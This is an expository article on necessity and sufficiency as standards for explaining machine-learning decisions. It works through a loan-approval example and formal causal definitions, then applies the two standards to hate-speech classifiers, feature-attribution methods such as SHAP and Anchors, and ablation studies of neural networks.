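# Necessity and sufficiency as standards for explaining a model's decision

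## What it means for something to be necessary or sufficient for a model's decision

Banks, employers and websites use machine-learning models to make or advise on decisions about people, who may want to know why a model decided as it did. An explanation is usually a short list of reasons. The list might name entries on a loan form, words in a post, a group of units inside a neural network, or a step in the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Here, a factor is anything that such a list can name.

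Two standards apply to a list of factors offered to explain a model's decision. The factors are sufficient if they produce the decision on their own, whatever the rest of the case. They are necessary if the decision would change without them. Philosophers and lawyers worked with both notions for decades before computer scientists took them up, and Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, call them "the building blocks of all successful explanations". A list can do well by one standard and badly by the other, especially when a model has more than one route to the same output.

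An investigator can measure sufficiency with a keep-only test, which involves keeping the named factors, replacing everything else, and checking whether the decision stays the same. A removal test measures necessity. In this test, the investigator replaces only the named factors and checks whether the decision changes.

### The definitions in logic

In propositional logic, x is sufficient for y if x implies y, and necessary for y if y implies x, so x is necessary for y exactly when y is sufficient for x. This equivalence causes no problems for inference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, Penelope remembers giving a lecture. Her remembering it is sufficient for inferring that the lecture is in the past, and its being in the past is necessary for her remembering it, but the memory did not produce the lecture. Watson and colleagues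 point out that x can be a necessary cause of y without y being a sufficient cause of x. A model computes in one direction, from factors to output, so a useful definition has to state what happens to the output when someone sets the factors.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines necessity and sufficiency for a model and one particular input. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. A set is contrastive (more plainly, a "flipping set") if changing only its features can change the output. A feature is necessary if it belongs to every sufficient set. Bassan and colleagues prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the output.

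Now take a lender whose model approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or if the applicant's income and credit history are both good:

approve = guarantor OR (income AND history)

One applicant has a good income, a good history and a guarantor, and the model approves the application. It would still approve without the guarantor, because of the income and history, and it would still approve without the good income or the good history, because of the guarantor. No factor is individually necessary, since removing any one of them doesn't change the decision. An explanation that listed only individually necessary factors would therefore be empty, even though there were reasons for the approval.

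The keep-only test gives a fuller answer. The guarantor passes on its own, and income and history pass together but not separately. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {guarantor} and {income, history}, because removing anything from either set makes it fail the test.

The model refuses the loan if we remove both guarantor and income, or both guarantor and history. If we remove income and history, it still approves because the guarantor remains. The smallest removals that flip the decision are therefore {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, history}. Each of these pairs is jointly necessary, because removing the whole pair changes the decision but removing either member alone does not. Joint necessity here means that the approval needed at least one member of the pair, not that it needed both.

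### Why a flip has to hit every sufficient set

Anyone who knows all the minimal sufficient sets can work out the flipping pairs without running the lender's model again. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this in general in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation, which answers "why this prediction?", and a minimal flipping set a contrastive explanation, which answers "why not another?". They showed that each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The proof rests on a result about diagnosing faulty systems that Reiter obtained in the 1980s, but the idea can be understood without it.

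A set of factors is sufficient if holding their values fixed guarantees the decision, whatever values the other factors take. Changing only factors outside a sufficient set therefore cannot flip the decision, so any change that flips it must include at least one factor from every sufficient set. Conversely, if the factors chosen for change include at least one from every sufficient set, the remaining factors contain no sufficient set. They do not guarantee the decision, so some choice of new values for the chosen factors will flip it.

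In the loan case, the minimal sufficient sets are {guarantor} and {income, history}. A set of features that can flip the decision must share a member with each of them, so it must include the guarantor and either income or history. The minimal sets that do this are {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, history}. The same reasoning works in reverse. A sufficient set must share a member with each of these pairs, so it must include either the guarantor or both income and history.

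Necessity and sufficiency are simpler to analyze when there is only one route to the decision. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a small example with one minimal sufficient set, features 2 and 3, and two flipping sets, feature 2 alone and feature 3 alone. A loan applicant with good income, good history and no guarantor is in the same position. Good income and good history are each necessary and together sufficient, so a removal test and a keep-only test identify the same factors.

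A second sufficient set is easy to overlook, even in a model small enough to read. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts "reads" for a short item if the item starts a new thread, or if it follows up an old thread and the user knows the author. For a short item that starts a new thread by a known author, they give {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation. Yet {short, known author} also fixes the prediction, since the tree predicts "reads" for such an item whether the thread is new or old. The tree classifies this item without testing the author, which is presumably why inspection missed the second explanation. By the theorem, if {short, new thread} were the only abductive explanation, changing the thread alone would flip the prediction, and it does not.

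The same distinction separates a minimal explanation from a complete one. "The applicant had a guarantor" is a correct minimal explanation of the approval, but a complete explanation names every factor that contributed, and income and history had also secured the loan. Which minimal explanation a person receives may depend only on the order of a search. A standard greedy method, described by Bassan and colleagues, starts with all the features and drops each one in turn if the rest are still sufficient. It ends with {income, history} if it tries dropping the guarantor first, and with {guarantor} if it tries income first. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient set will always return {guarantor} and leave out income and history.

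Listing either family of sets in full is enough for completeness. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that, because of the duality, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal flipping set. In this example, all three factors appear in both families. Listing a whole family can take a lot of computation, however, because the number of minimal sufficient sets for one input can grow exponentially with the number of features.

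### The definitions as probabilities

An investigator may not know every factor in a case, or may want an average over many cases. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three quantities for this purpose, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, set them out together. Write x for the presence of a factor and x′ for its absence, y for the outcome and y′ for its absence, and Y(x) for what the outcome would be if somebody set the factor to x. Then:

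- Probability of necessity: PN = P( Y(x′) = y′ | x, y )
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P( Y(x) = y | x′, y′ )
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P( Y(x) = y and Y(x′) = y′ )

PN concerns cases where the factor and the outcome both occurred, and gives the chance that the outcome would have failed without the factor. PS concerns cases where neither occurred, and gives the chance that adding the factor would have brought the outcome about. PNS is the chance, over all cases, that the outcome follows the factor both ways. One equation links them:

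PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x′, y′) × PS

Watson and colleagues use the same two names for simpler quantities. Their probability of sufficiency is the share of cases with the factor that have the outcome, and their probability of necessity is the share of cases with the outcome that have the factor. They compare these to a classifier's precision and recall. The numbers below are for a population of loan applicants in which half have a guarantor, half have a good income and half have a good history, independently of one another.

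| Factor | PN (Tian and Pearl) | PS (Tian and Pearl) | PNS (Tian and Pearl) | Sufficiency (Watson and colleagues) | Necessity (Watson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Income | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| History | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/5 |

The guarantor's PN is 3/4 because one in four applicants with a guarantor also has both good income and good history and would get the loan anyway. The applicant in the running example is in that quarter, so the probability that the guarantor was necessary for that person is zero. The 3/4 reflects the applicants with a guarantor who lack good income or good history. Income's figure under one scheme is nearly twice its figure under the other, so a statement that a factor has "a probability of necessity of 0.6" means little unless the reader knows which definition produced it.

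Pearl's PS also differs somewhat from a keep-only test, which starts with an applicant who has the factor and removes everything else. PS starts with applicants who lack the factor and whom the model refused, and adds the factor to them.

These quantities are hard to determine in medicine or law because nobody observes the same person both with and without the exposure. Tian and Pearl show that trial and survey data generally give only bounds. For example, if nothing confounds the comparison, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the rate of the outcome with the factor divided by the rate without it. Courts that assign responsibility when RR exceeds 2 are in effect requiring PN above one half. This difficulty largely goes away with a model, because an investigator who can run the lender's model can feed it the same application with and without the guarantor.

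### What goes in when a factor comes out

A model usually can't process a form with no entry for income, so testing it "without the good income" means running it with some other income. Every keep-only test and every removal test replaces some input values with others in this way, and its result is relative to the replacements used.

Suppose the investigator keeps only the applicant's income and fills in the other two entries from a pool of past customers, none with a guarantor and nine in ten with a good credit history. The model approves nine times in ten, so income looks almost sufficient. If the customers in the pool all have bad histories instead, the model never approves. Removal tests also depend on the replacement values. If the investigator removes the guarantor and replaces the applicant's income with the average income, and the average counts as good, the model still approves.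 The pair {guarantor, income} then seems not to matter, because the test replaced one good income with another.

Watson and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining their measures relative to a "context", a probability distribution that supplies the replacement values. They show that several familiar methods, including Shapley values, measure sufficiency relative to such a distribution. The logical definitions avoid choosing a distribution by considering all possible replacements. A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other features are replaced, while a flipping set needs only one replacement of its own values that changes the decision. As a result, a single combination of values that no real applicant would have can disqualify a set that is sufficient in practice.

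The same tests, and the same problem, apply inside a model. Researchers remove a component of a neural network by ablation, which means replacing its output with zero, an average, or the value it takes on another input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the last of these with a grammatical example. On the input "The manager", a language model should continue with "is". The experimenter takes one component's value from a run on "The managers", inserts it into the run on "The manager", and measures how far the model shifts towards "are". Mueller notes that zero is a poor replacement for most components because zero is not their default output. An average can be just as poor, because it may be a state the network never enters. For example, if the values of two units always lie on a circle, their average is the centre of that circle.

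Ablation is the main tool for finding circuits, subsets of a network's components and connections that researchers say carry out a particular task. The steps in a chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its answer, are another kind of factor. An experimenter can delete or rewrite a step and see whether the answer changes.

### Redundancy and backup

The loan model's two routes to approval can work in two ways. One lender might run both checks on every application and approve if either succeeds. Another might look for a guarantor first and examine income and history only if there is none. The two lenders would give the same answer to every possible application. But when an applicant has all three factors, both checks succeed at the first lender, while the second never checks income and history.

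The first arrangement is redundancy, which philosophers call overdetermination: two or more factors are active at once, and each would be enough. In the second, the check on income and history is a backup mechanism, a part that contributes little or nothing until the main part fails and then takes over. Philosophers call this preemption. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, remarks that the exact meaning of both terms tends to remain elusive. But the difference between the two lenders is in the mechanism, and no experiment that changes only the application form can detect it.

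It also affects what counts as a complete explanation. At the second lender, the guarantor alone produced the decision, so an explanation that named only the guarantor would cover everything that contributed. Some authors also require a complete explanation to include whatever would have produced the same decision without the guarantor.

Redundancy and preemption both defeat the simplest test for a cause, which lawyers call the but-for test. It removes one factor at a time, and A counts as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. The stock example of redundancy is a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest. Removing one leaves the other to start the fire, so neither counts as a cause. The stock example of preemption is a pair of children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first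 and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so her throw does not count as a cause under the test, although everybody would blame her.

Mueller applies both cases to neural networks. In a case of redundancy, two units might each push a third close to its ceiling. When both are active, the second push adds hardly anything, so ablating either one barely changes the third, and a researcher who ablates one component at a time would discard both. Backup is somewhat easier to find, because the researcher can ablate a component already known to matter and look for others that have begun to affect the output. With redundancy, the researcher has no known component to start from and may have to search over sets of components. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 components, and the number of larger sets soon becomes unmanageable.

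Mueller also writes that simple ablation would find the main component of a preempting pair and miss only the backup. That seems too optimistic as a general rule. It holds if the backup compensates for only part of the loss. A backup that compensated fully would leave the output unchanged and hide the main component too, as Billy's throw hides Suzy's. In 2024, Mueller could point to documented cases of backup in large language models but to none of simultaneous overdetermination. The effects of components that push towards the same output often add up instead, so removing any one of them measurably changes the output.

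### Three repairs to the but-for test

Philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists have proposed definitions of cause that try to keep what is right in the but-for test. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, uses the example of a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the fire also needed flammable material and the absence of a working sprinkler. Mackie calls it an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Formally, A is an INUS condition of P if "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Income fits this definition, with history as X and the guarantor as Y. The guarantor is sufficient alone, and Mackie classes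 such a factor as "at least" an INUS condition.

An INUS condition is not necessarily the cause on a given occasion, however. For "A caused P" to be true, Mackie also requires that A and X were present and that every rival sufficient condition was absent. The last requirement fits the fire example, where investigators ruled out the oil stove. But for the applicant with all three factors, it rules out income as a cause because the guarantor was there, and the guarantor because good income and good history were there. Mackie's full account therefore identifies none of the factors as a cause, just as the but-for test did. Mackie allowed for special cases and did not claim to capture every use of "cause", but writers who cite INUS as the solution to redundancy have usually left out the requirement that rival sufficient conditions be absent.

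The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test without that clause, called NESS for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under his definition, quoted in Beckers (2020), *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, a condition was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that all actually held, and that set was enough to bring about the result but would not have been enough without it. The factor must be necessary for the set to be sufficient, but the outcome may have other support. The guarantor qualifies through the set {guarantor}, and income and history qualify through {income, history}, so all three are causes. In the terms used above, a factor passes the NESS test if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. By the duality, these are the same factors that belong to at least one minimal flipping set.

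Cases with a backup cause are harder for the NESS test. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, discusses Wright's example, in which Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, and Sharon shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem to form a sufficient set for death, and the poisoning is a necessary element of that set, so Paula seems to count as a cause. Wright replied that the set must also include Victoria being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that on any obvious reading of "sufficient", the poisoning and the drinking are enough without that condition, because Victoria is either alive at that moment and killed by the poison, or already dead.

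Halpern repairs this by requiring strong sufficiency, which means that a set must remain sufficient when the investigator also holds fixed any other facts that were true on the occasion. At the second lender, the check on income and history did not produce an approval. If the investigator holds that fact fixed, good income and good history no longer guarantee the loan, so those two factors are removed and the guarantor remains. At the first lender, both checks succeeded, so there is no such fact to add and all three factors stay. Beckers keeps NESS differently, by adding a difference-making condition. Roughly, there must be some alternative to the cause under which the NESS relation would not have held.

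Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl approached the problem from the counterfactual side, and their definition of actual cause has gone through three versions. All of them describe a situation by variables and by equations that fix each variable's value from the others. The version in Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, has three clauses:

1. The proposed cause and the outcome both actually occurred.
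2. There is some set of other variables such that, if they stay at their actual values while the proposed cause takes a different value, the outcome does not occur.
3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first two clauses.

The second clause is a but-for test that allows parts of the actual story to be frozen. In the bottle case, Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If we freeze that fact and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Freezing other facts would not make the outcome depend on Billy's throw. The second lender's decision has the same structure. If we freeze the fact that the income-and-history check did not approve and remove the guarantor, the applicant gets no loan. The guarantor alone is the cause. At the first lender that check did approve, so freezing its result does not make the loan depend on the guarantor, and no single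 factor meets the clauses. The causes are the pairs {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, history}, which are again the minimal flipping sets, and each factor is only part of a cause.

The two earlier versions let the investigator set other variables to values they did not actually have, and on those versions each of the three factors counts as a cause in its own right. This freedom can give implausible results, as shown by an example in Halpern's paper that has exactly the form of the loan rule. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots. A loads B's gun but B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots. On the original version, A's loading is a cause of death because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. Similarly, an applicant with a guarantor, a good income and a bad credit history would be told that the good income helped to secure the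 loan. The later versions exclude this result.

All of these verdicts depend on how someone describes the case. If the forest-fire model gains variables that record whether the fire came from lightning only, the match only or both, then lightning and the match each become full causes under the 2015 definition, where before each was only part of a cause. Halpern regards this as a virtue, because including such variables shows an interest in the mechanism. He acknowledges that nobody can prove a definition of cause to be the right one, and that the most one can show is that it is useful.

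The definition is hard to apply to real models because it requires finding a set of variables to freeze, and the number of candidate sets doubles with each variable added. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces this search with an average over randomly drawn sets, which gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. Its main example is also a bank, which rejects all women and checks credit only for men. The bank rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit. A man with her credit would have failed the check, and a woman with good credit would have been rejected without one, so the but-for test counts neither gender nor credit as a cause. Freezing the fact that Alice never failed a credit check identifies her gender as the cause, because a man would then have been accepted. The paper's score ranks credit above gender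 when no variables are frozen, and gender above credit when variables are frozen at their actual values.

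## Which words made a classifier flag a post as hate speech

Some hate speech classifiers flag a post merely because it names a group. Finding this fault requires separating a word's necessity for the flag from its sufficiency. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with the sentence "I hate women". Hate speech here means an attack on people for belonging to a protected group, so a good classifier should stop flagging the sentence if "oranges" replaces "women". The word "women" should therefore have high necessity. But it should have low sufficiency, because the classifier should not flag every sentence that mentions women.

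### Scoring each word twice

Most methods for explaining a text classifier give each word a single importance score. Balkır and colleagues give each word two scores, one for necessity and one for sufficiency. To find the necessity score, they replace the word, alone or together with some of the others, and measure how often the classifier stops flagging the post. To find the sufficiency score, they keep the word, replace some or all of the others, and measure how often the classifier still flags the post.

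Each score is a weighted average. In the necessity average, a replacement of k words has weight 1/k, so changing only the word being scored counts most. In the sufficiency average, the weight is 1/(n − k) for a sentence of n words, so keeping only that word counts most. The scores are therefore softened versions of two tests, one that removes only the word and one that keeps only the word. A redundant word can still have some necessity, because some of the replacements also remove the word that duplicates it.

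Deleting words would leave broken sentences, so a language model fills each gap with one to seven new words. Balkır and colleagues trained this model, a version of GPT-2, on 130,430 posts that annotators had labelled harmless. A language model trained on all kinds of posts would often write something hateful around the word "Muslims". A sound classifier would rightly flag the result, but the method would attribute the flag to "Muslims" instead of to the words the language model had added.

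Balkır and colleagues took 120 openly hateful sentences about women or Muslims from HateCheck, a suite of short templates with a slot for the name of a group. They generated 66,120 altered versions and ran these through six classifiers built on the language model BERT. Two classifiers were trained on each of three collections of posts from Twitter and Reddit, one to detect hate speech and the other to detect abuse of any kind.

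For a classifier trained to detect hate speech, the group's name in "These Muslims disgust me so much" had a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 1. The necessity of "disgust" was only 0.2, so the classifier usually still flagged the sentence when harmless wording replaced the verb. When the sentence was about women instead, the group's name and the verb each had a necessity above 0.95 and a sufficiency below 0.4. In that case the classifier needed both a target and hostility to flag the sentence, as it should.

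### False alarms from the name of a group

A word's sufficiency in hateful sentences predicted the classifier's errors on harmless ones. The table shows the average scores for each group's name and the share of neutral or friendly mentions of that group, such as "I live with two Muslims", that the classifier flagged.

| Training data and label | Women: necessity | Women: sufficiency | Women: false alarms | Muslims: necessity | Muslims: sufficiency | Muslims: false alarms |
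|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

Across the twelve combinations of classifier and group, sufficiency correlates strongly with false alarms (about 0.95), though the sample is small and the classifiers are closely related. Necessity predicts false alarms much less well. The Founta hate classifier has almost the same necessity score for women as for Muslims, yet it flagged 2% of harmless sentences about women and 78% of those about Muslims.

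Classifiers with low necessity scores tend to flag hostility that has no protected target. The Founta abuse classifier has the lowest necessity scores for both groups. It flagged 72% of attacks on individuals, 45% of attacks on unprotected groups such as artists, and 37% of hostile remarks about objects, a category that includes "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate classifier has the highest necessity scores. It flagged 2% of the attacks on unprotected groups and none of the attacks on individuals or remarks about objects. The pattern is weaker in the middle of the range, where the two other abuse classifiers have almost identical necessity scores, but one flagged 28% of attacks on individuals and the other 61%. HateCheck labels such attacks "not hateful", but abuse classifiers have learned to catch them, so it is harsh to count these flags as errors, although flagging the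 cauliflower remark would be a mistake whether the label is hate or abuse.

The Founta abuse classifier could apparently flag a hateful sentence about Muslims on either of two grounds. The group's name was usually enough, and hostile language without the name was quite often enough too. This redundancy lowered the necessity of the name to 0.65, compared with 0.89 for the Founta hate classifier. An auditor who ran only removal tests would therefore have thought the abuse classifier less biased, although both classifiers raised false alarms about Muslims at the same rate.

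These classifiers are old, and many platforms and researchers now prompt a large language model instead. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 misclassified about 8% of HateCheck's neutral mentions of groups and 15% of the positive ones. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current models from Chinese providers on 421 templates, filling each with seven different groups. Differences between groups in false alarms mostly disappeared when they compared sentences that differed only in the group named. One model had flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, but 8 of the 13 flagged statements used slurs that the group has reclaimed, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

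The models still made the opposite error of missing hateful statements. One missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often. The first model flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but passed the sentence when "women" replaced "trans people". The group's name was therefore necessary for the flag, which no definition of hate speech supports, since women are a protected group too.

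### Tools that favour one standard

Researchers who evaluate explanations of text classifiers often run both tests. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out the usual formulas in a benchmark for rationales, the snippets of text that supposedly support a model's output. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its original prediction on the full text x, and r for the rationale:

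- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the confidence a classifier loses when the chosen words are removed, and sufficiency is the confidence it loses when only those words are kept, so a good explanation scores high on the first and low on the second. On film reviews, LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one input, scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for words ranked at random. The two tests can rank methods differently. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, ranking words by the model's attention weights did slightly better than chance on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse than chance on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

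Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can diverge when a text contains redundant evidence. If either of two passages alone would make the classifier call a film review negative, a rationale that quotes only one of them gets an excellent sufficiency score but a comprehensiveness score near zero. DeYoung and colleagues expect human rationales to be sufficient but not always comprehensive, so for several of their datasets they paid annotators to mark all the supporting evidence in a set of test documents.

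Other tools take one side. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction by a rule that is nearly sufficient for it. For the Founta hate classifier, such a rule might be "the post contains the word 'Muslims'". The precision of a rule A, as *MAnchors* (2025) restates it, is the chance that an altered input z gets the same prediction as the original x, given that z satisfies A:

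precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A )

The method picks the rule that covers the most inputs among those that very probably reach a set precision. In a user study, people with anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than people with linear explanations or none. However, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an anchor that has exceptions (precision below 1) is completely uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can behave in any way and still produce the same anchor. The anchor is informative if the depth is limited.

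In formal logic, a minimal sufficient set allows no exceptions. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) joins all of a decision's minimal sufficient sets with "or" and calls the result the complete reason. In its example, a university admits Greg, and the complete reason has the form E AND (P OR W), where E stands for passing the entrance exam and P and W for two other facts about him. His minimal sufficient sets are {E, P} and {E, W}. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) derive the minimal flipping sets from the same formula. Greg's are {E} and {P, W}, so passing the exam was necessary on its own, while P and W were necessary only jointly.

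Counterfactual explanations take the side of necessity. They show a person a case as close as possible to their own in which the model decides differently. The standard recipe searches for a new input c that minimises

loss( f(c), desired outcome ) + λ × distance( c, x )

where λ sets how much closeness counts. Since a flip has to hit every sufficient set, the counterfactual for a decision with several independent grounds may be far from the original case. It also won't tell the person that one of those grounds would have been enough.

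In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues used counterfactuals to test the necessity and sufficiency of the features ranked highest by LIME and SHAP, another scoring method. They took 200 cases from each of three datasets about income and credit. To test necessity, they let a search program change only one top-ranked feature and counted how often the program could reverse the decision. To test sufficiency, they froze that feature and let the program change everything else.

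In a German credit dataset with 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and many of the scores were below 30%. Changing features outside the top three almost always changed the model's decision. Freezing a top feature hardly ever stopped the program from finding a counterfactual, so sufficiency was close to zero. In a lending dataset, one feature was dominant, the grade that the lender itself gives each loan, but even its sufficiency stayed below 20% with the program that looked for varied counterfactuals.

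This comparison is between a single feature and seventeen others. Mothilal and colleagues also asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per case, and a yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so its necessity could not exceed one in eight. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary. The results are evidence against reading "most important" as "decisive alone", but they do not show that the rankings are arbitrary.

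### What a Shapley value averages

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the proceeds of a joint project among its members. In an explanation, the members are features and the proceeds are the model's output. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in S keep their actual values. The Shapley value of feature j among n features is

φ(j) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

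where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The formula is easier to follow as a queue. Features arrive one at a time in random order, each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

A feature that arrives first joins an empty set, so its credit is the result of a keep-only test. A feature that arrives last completes the input, so its credit is what the model would lose without it, which is a removal test. With two features there are no other positions, and the Shapley value is the plain average of the two tests. Suppose A and B are both present, and the output is 1 if the rule holds and 0 otherwise:

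| Rule | Credit when A arrives first | Credit when A arrives last | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A AND B | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

By symmetry, B also gets 1/2 under each rule. Either feature is sufficient alone under OR, whereas both are necessary under AND. The Shapley values are the same for both rules, so they can't be used to determine whether features are redundant or needed together. In the loan example, the guarantor gets 2/3 and income and history get 1/6 each, because the guarantor gets the credit in every order except the two in which it comes last. These values rank the three factors sensibly, but nobody could work out the lender's rule from them.

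The word "Muslims" had similar average SHAP scores in two classifiers, 0.39 in the Founta abuse classifier and 0.37 in the Davidson abuse classifier. In the Founta classifier, the word was often enough on its own to get a post flagged, with a sufficiency of 0.82 and a necessity of 0.65. In the Davidson classifier, it mostly worked together with other words, with a sufficiency of 0.41 and a necessity of 0.83. The Founta classifier flagged 78% of harmless mentions and the Davidson classifier flagged 22%, a difference that the SHAP scores don't reflect. Across the twelve combinations, SHAP scores had a correlation of about 0.76 with false alarms, but sufficiency scores correlated more strongly.

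Mothilal and colleagues, like Watson and colleagues before them, treat Shapley values as a measure of sufficiency, because each term in the sum measures whether the output appears when a feature is added. That reading is fair for each term, but when all the other features are already present, adding a feature and removing it are the same comparison. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that a class of methods that includes Shapley values can do no better than random guessing on some concrete tasks, including finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

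### Asking for both at once

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, look for a single set of features that passes both tests. They compare a model's prediction f(x) with three averages: the prediction when only the set S keeps its values, the prediction when only S loses them, and a baseline in which every feature is replaced. For a chosen size limit, they minimise

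α × | f(x) − f(S kept) | + (1 − α) × | f(S removed) − f(baseline) |

The method searches only for sufficiency when α = 1 and only for necessity when α = 0. Necessity here means that removing S takes the prediction all the way back to the baseline, which differs from flipping the decision.

They prove that a sufficient set and a necessary set must overlap if at least one of them keeps its property when features are added and the original prediction is far enough from the baseline. The reason resembles the hitting-set argument for flipped decisions. When one set contains the other, the larger set is both sufficient and necessary. This happens for A OR B, where {A} is sufficient but only {A, B} is necessary, and for A AND B, where {A} is necessary but only {A, B} is sufficient. When neither set contains the other, their union is both sufficient and necessary.

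The two explanations differ when important features lie outside the sufficient set. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* tests a network that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The sufficient sets covered one or two of the bleeds in a scan but never all of them, because one or two were enough for the prediction. The necessary sets covered at least part of every bleed. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set could think that the network had missed the rest. However, masking a necessary set may not change the decision. In one scan, masking the set lowered the network's output to about 0.64, its output for an average image. That met the paper's definition of necessity, but if the cut-off is one half, the network would still have reported bleeding.

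Bharti and colleagues also scored several existing methods, including Integrated Gradients and two based on Shapley values, on 20 brain scans and 100 photographs of smiling people. Many of these methods found small sufficient sets, but none reliably found necessary sets; only searches designed to find necessary sets did. When a network uses many redundant cues, a standard heat map is therefore likely to show enough evidence for the decision but not all of it.

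### Text that the model never saw

Most of these tests run a classifier on inputs unlike any in its training data, such as a sentence with half its words deleted. The usual objection, which Hooker and colleagues raised in 2019, is that confidence may fall because the input is strange and not because the word is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject this form of the objection. They argue that the cause is unambiguous for a given trained model, because the experimenter replaced the words and the prediction changed, and that a model used to such inputs would be a different model.

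They think the real problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words, then tests it by replacing each word with a blank marker. The classifier never saw the marker in training, so its response to the marker depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. Every importance score compares the classifier's response to the real word with that accidental response.

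Their remedy is to add to the training data inputs with most of their words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and changed the test scores greatly. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a random search in an ordinary model found small sets of words that left it slightly more confident than the full text did. After the new training, the best sets from the same search left the model about 15 points less confident than the full text did. Much of the apparent sufficiency had come from the model's erratic response to fragments. But the retrained model is a different model, as Hase and colleagues said in reply to Hooker, so the remedy helps a company willing to deploy the retrained version but does little for an outside auditor who has to explain the one already in use.

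*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the remedy a requirement. Under its definition, an explanation is faithful only if the altered inputs it relies on are of a kind included in the model's training, which rules out ordinary deletion. Less strict approaches change the test instead of the model. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes "soft" versions of the ERASER measures, which blank out part of each word's numerical representation instead of the whole word. *Noiser* (2025) adds small amounts of noise to the representations. These inputs are less strange, but weakening a word is not the same as removing it, so the results are weaker evidence of what the model would do without it.

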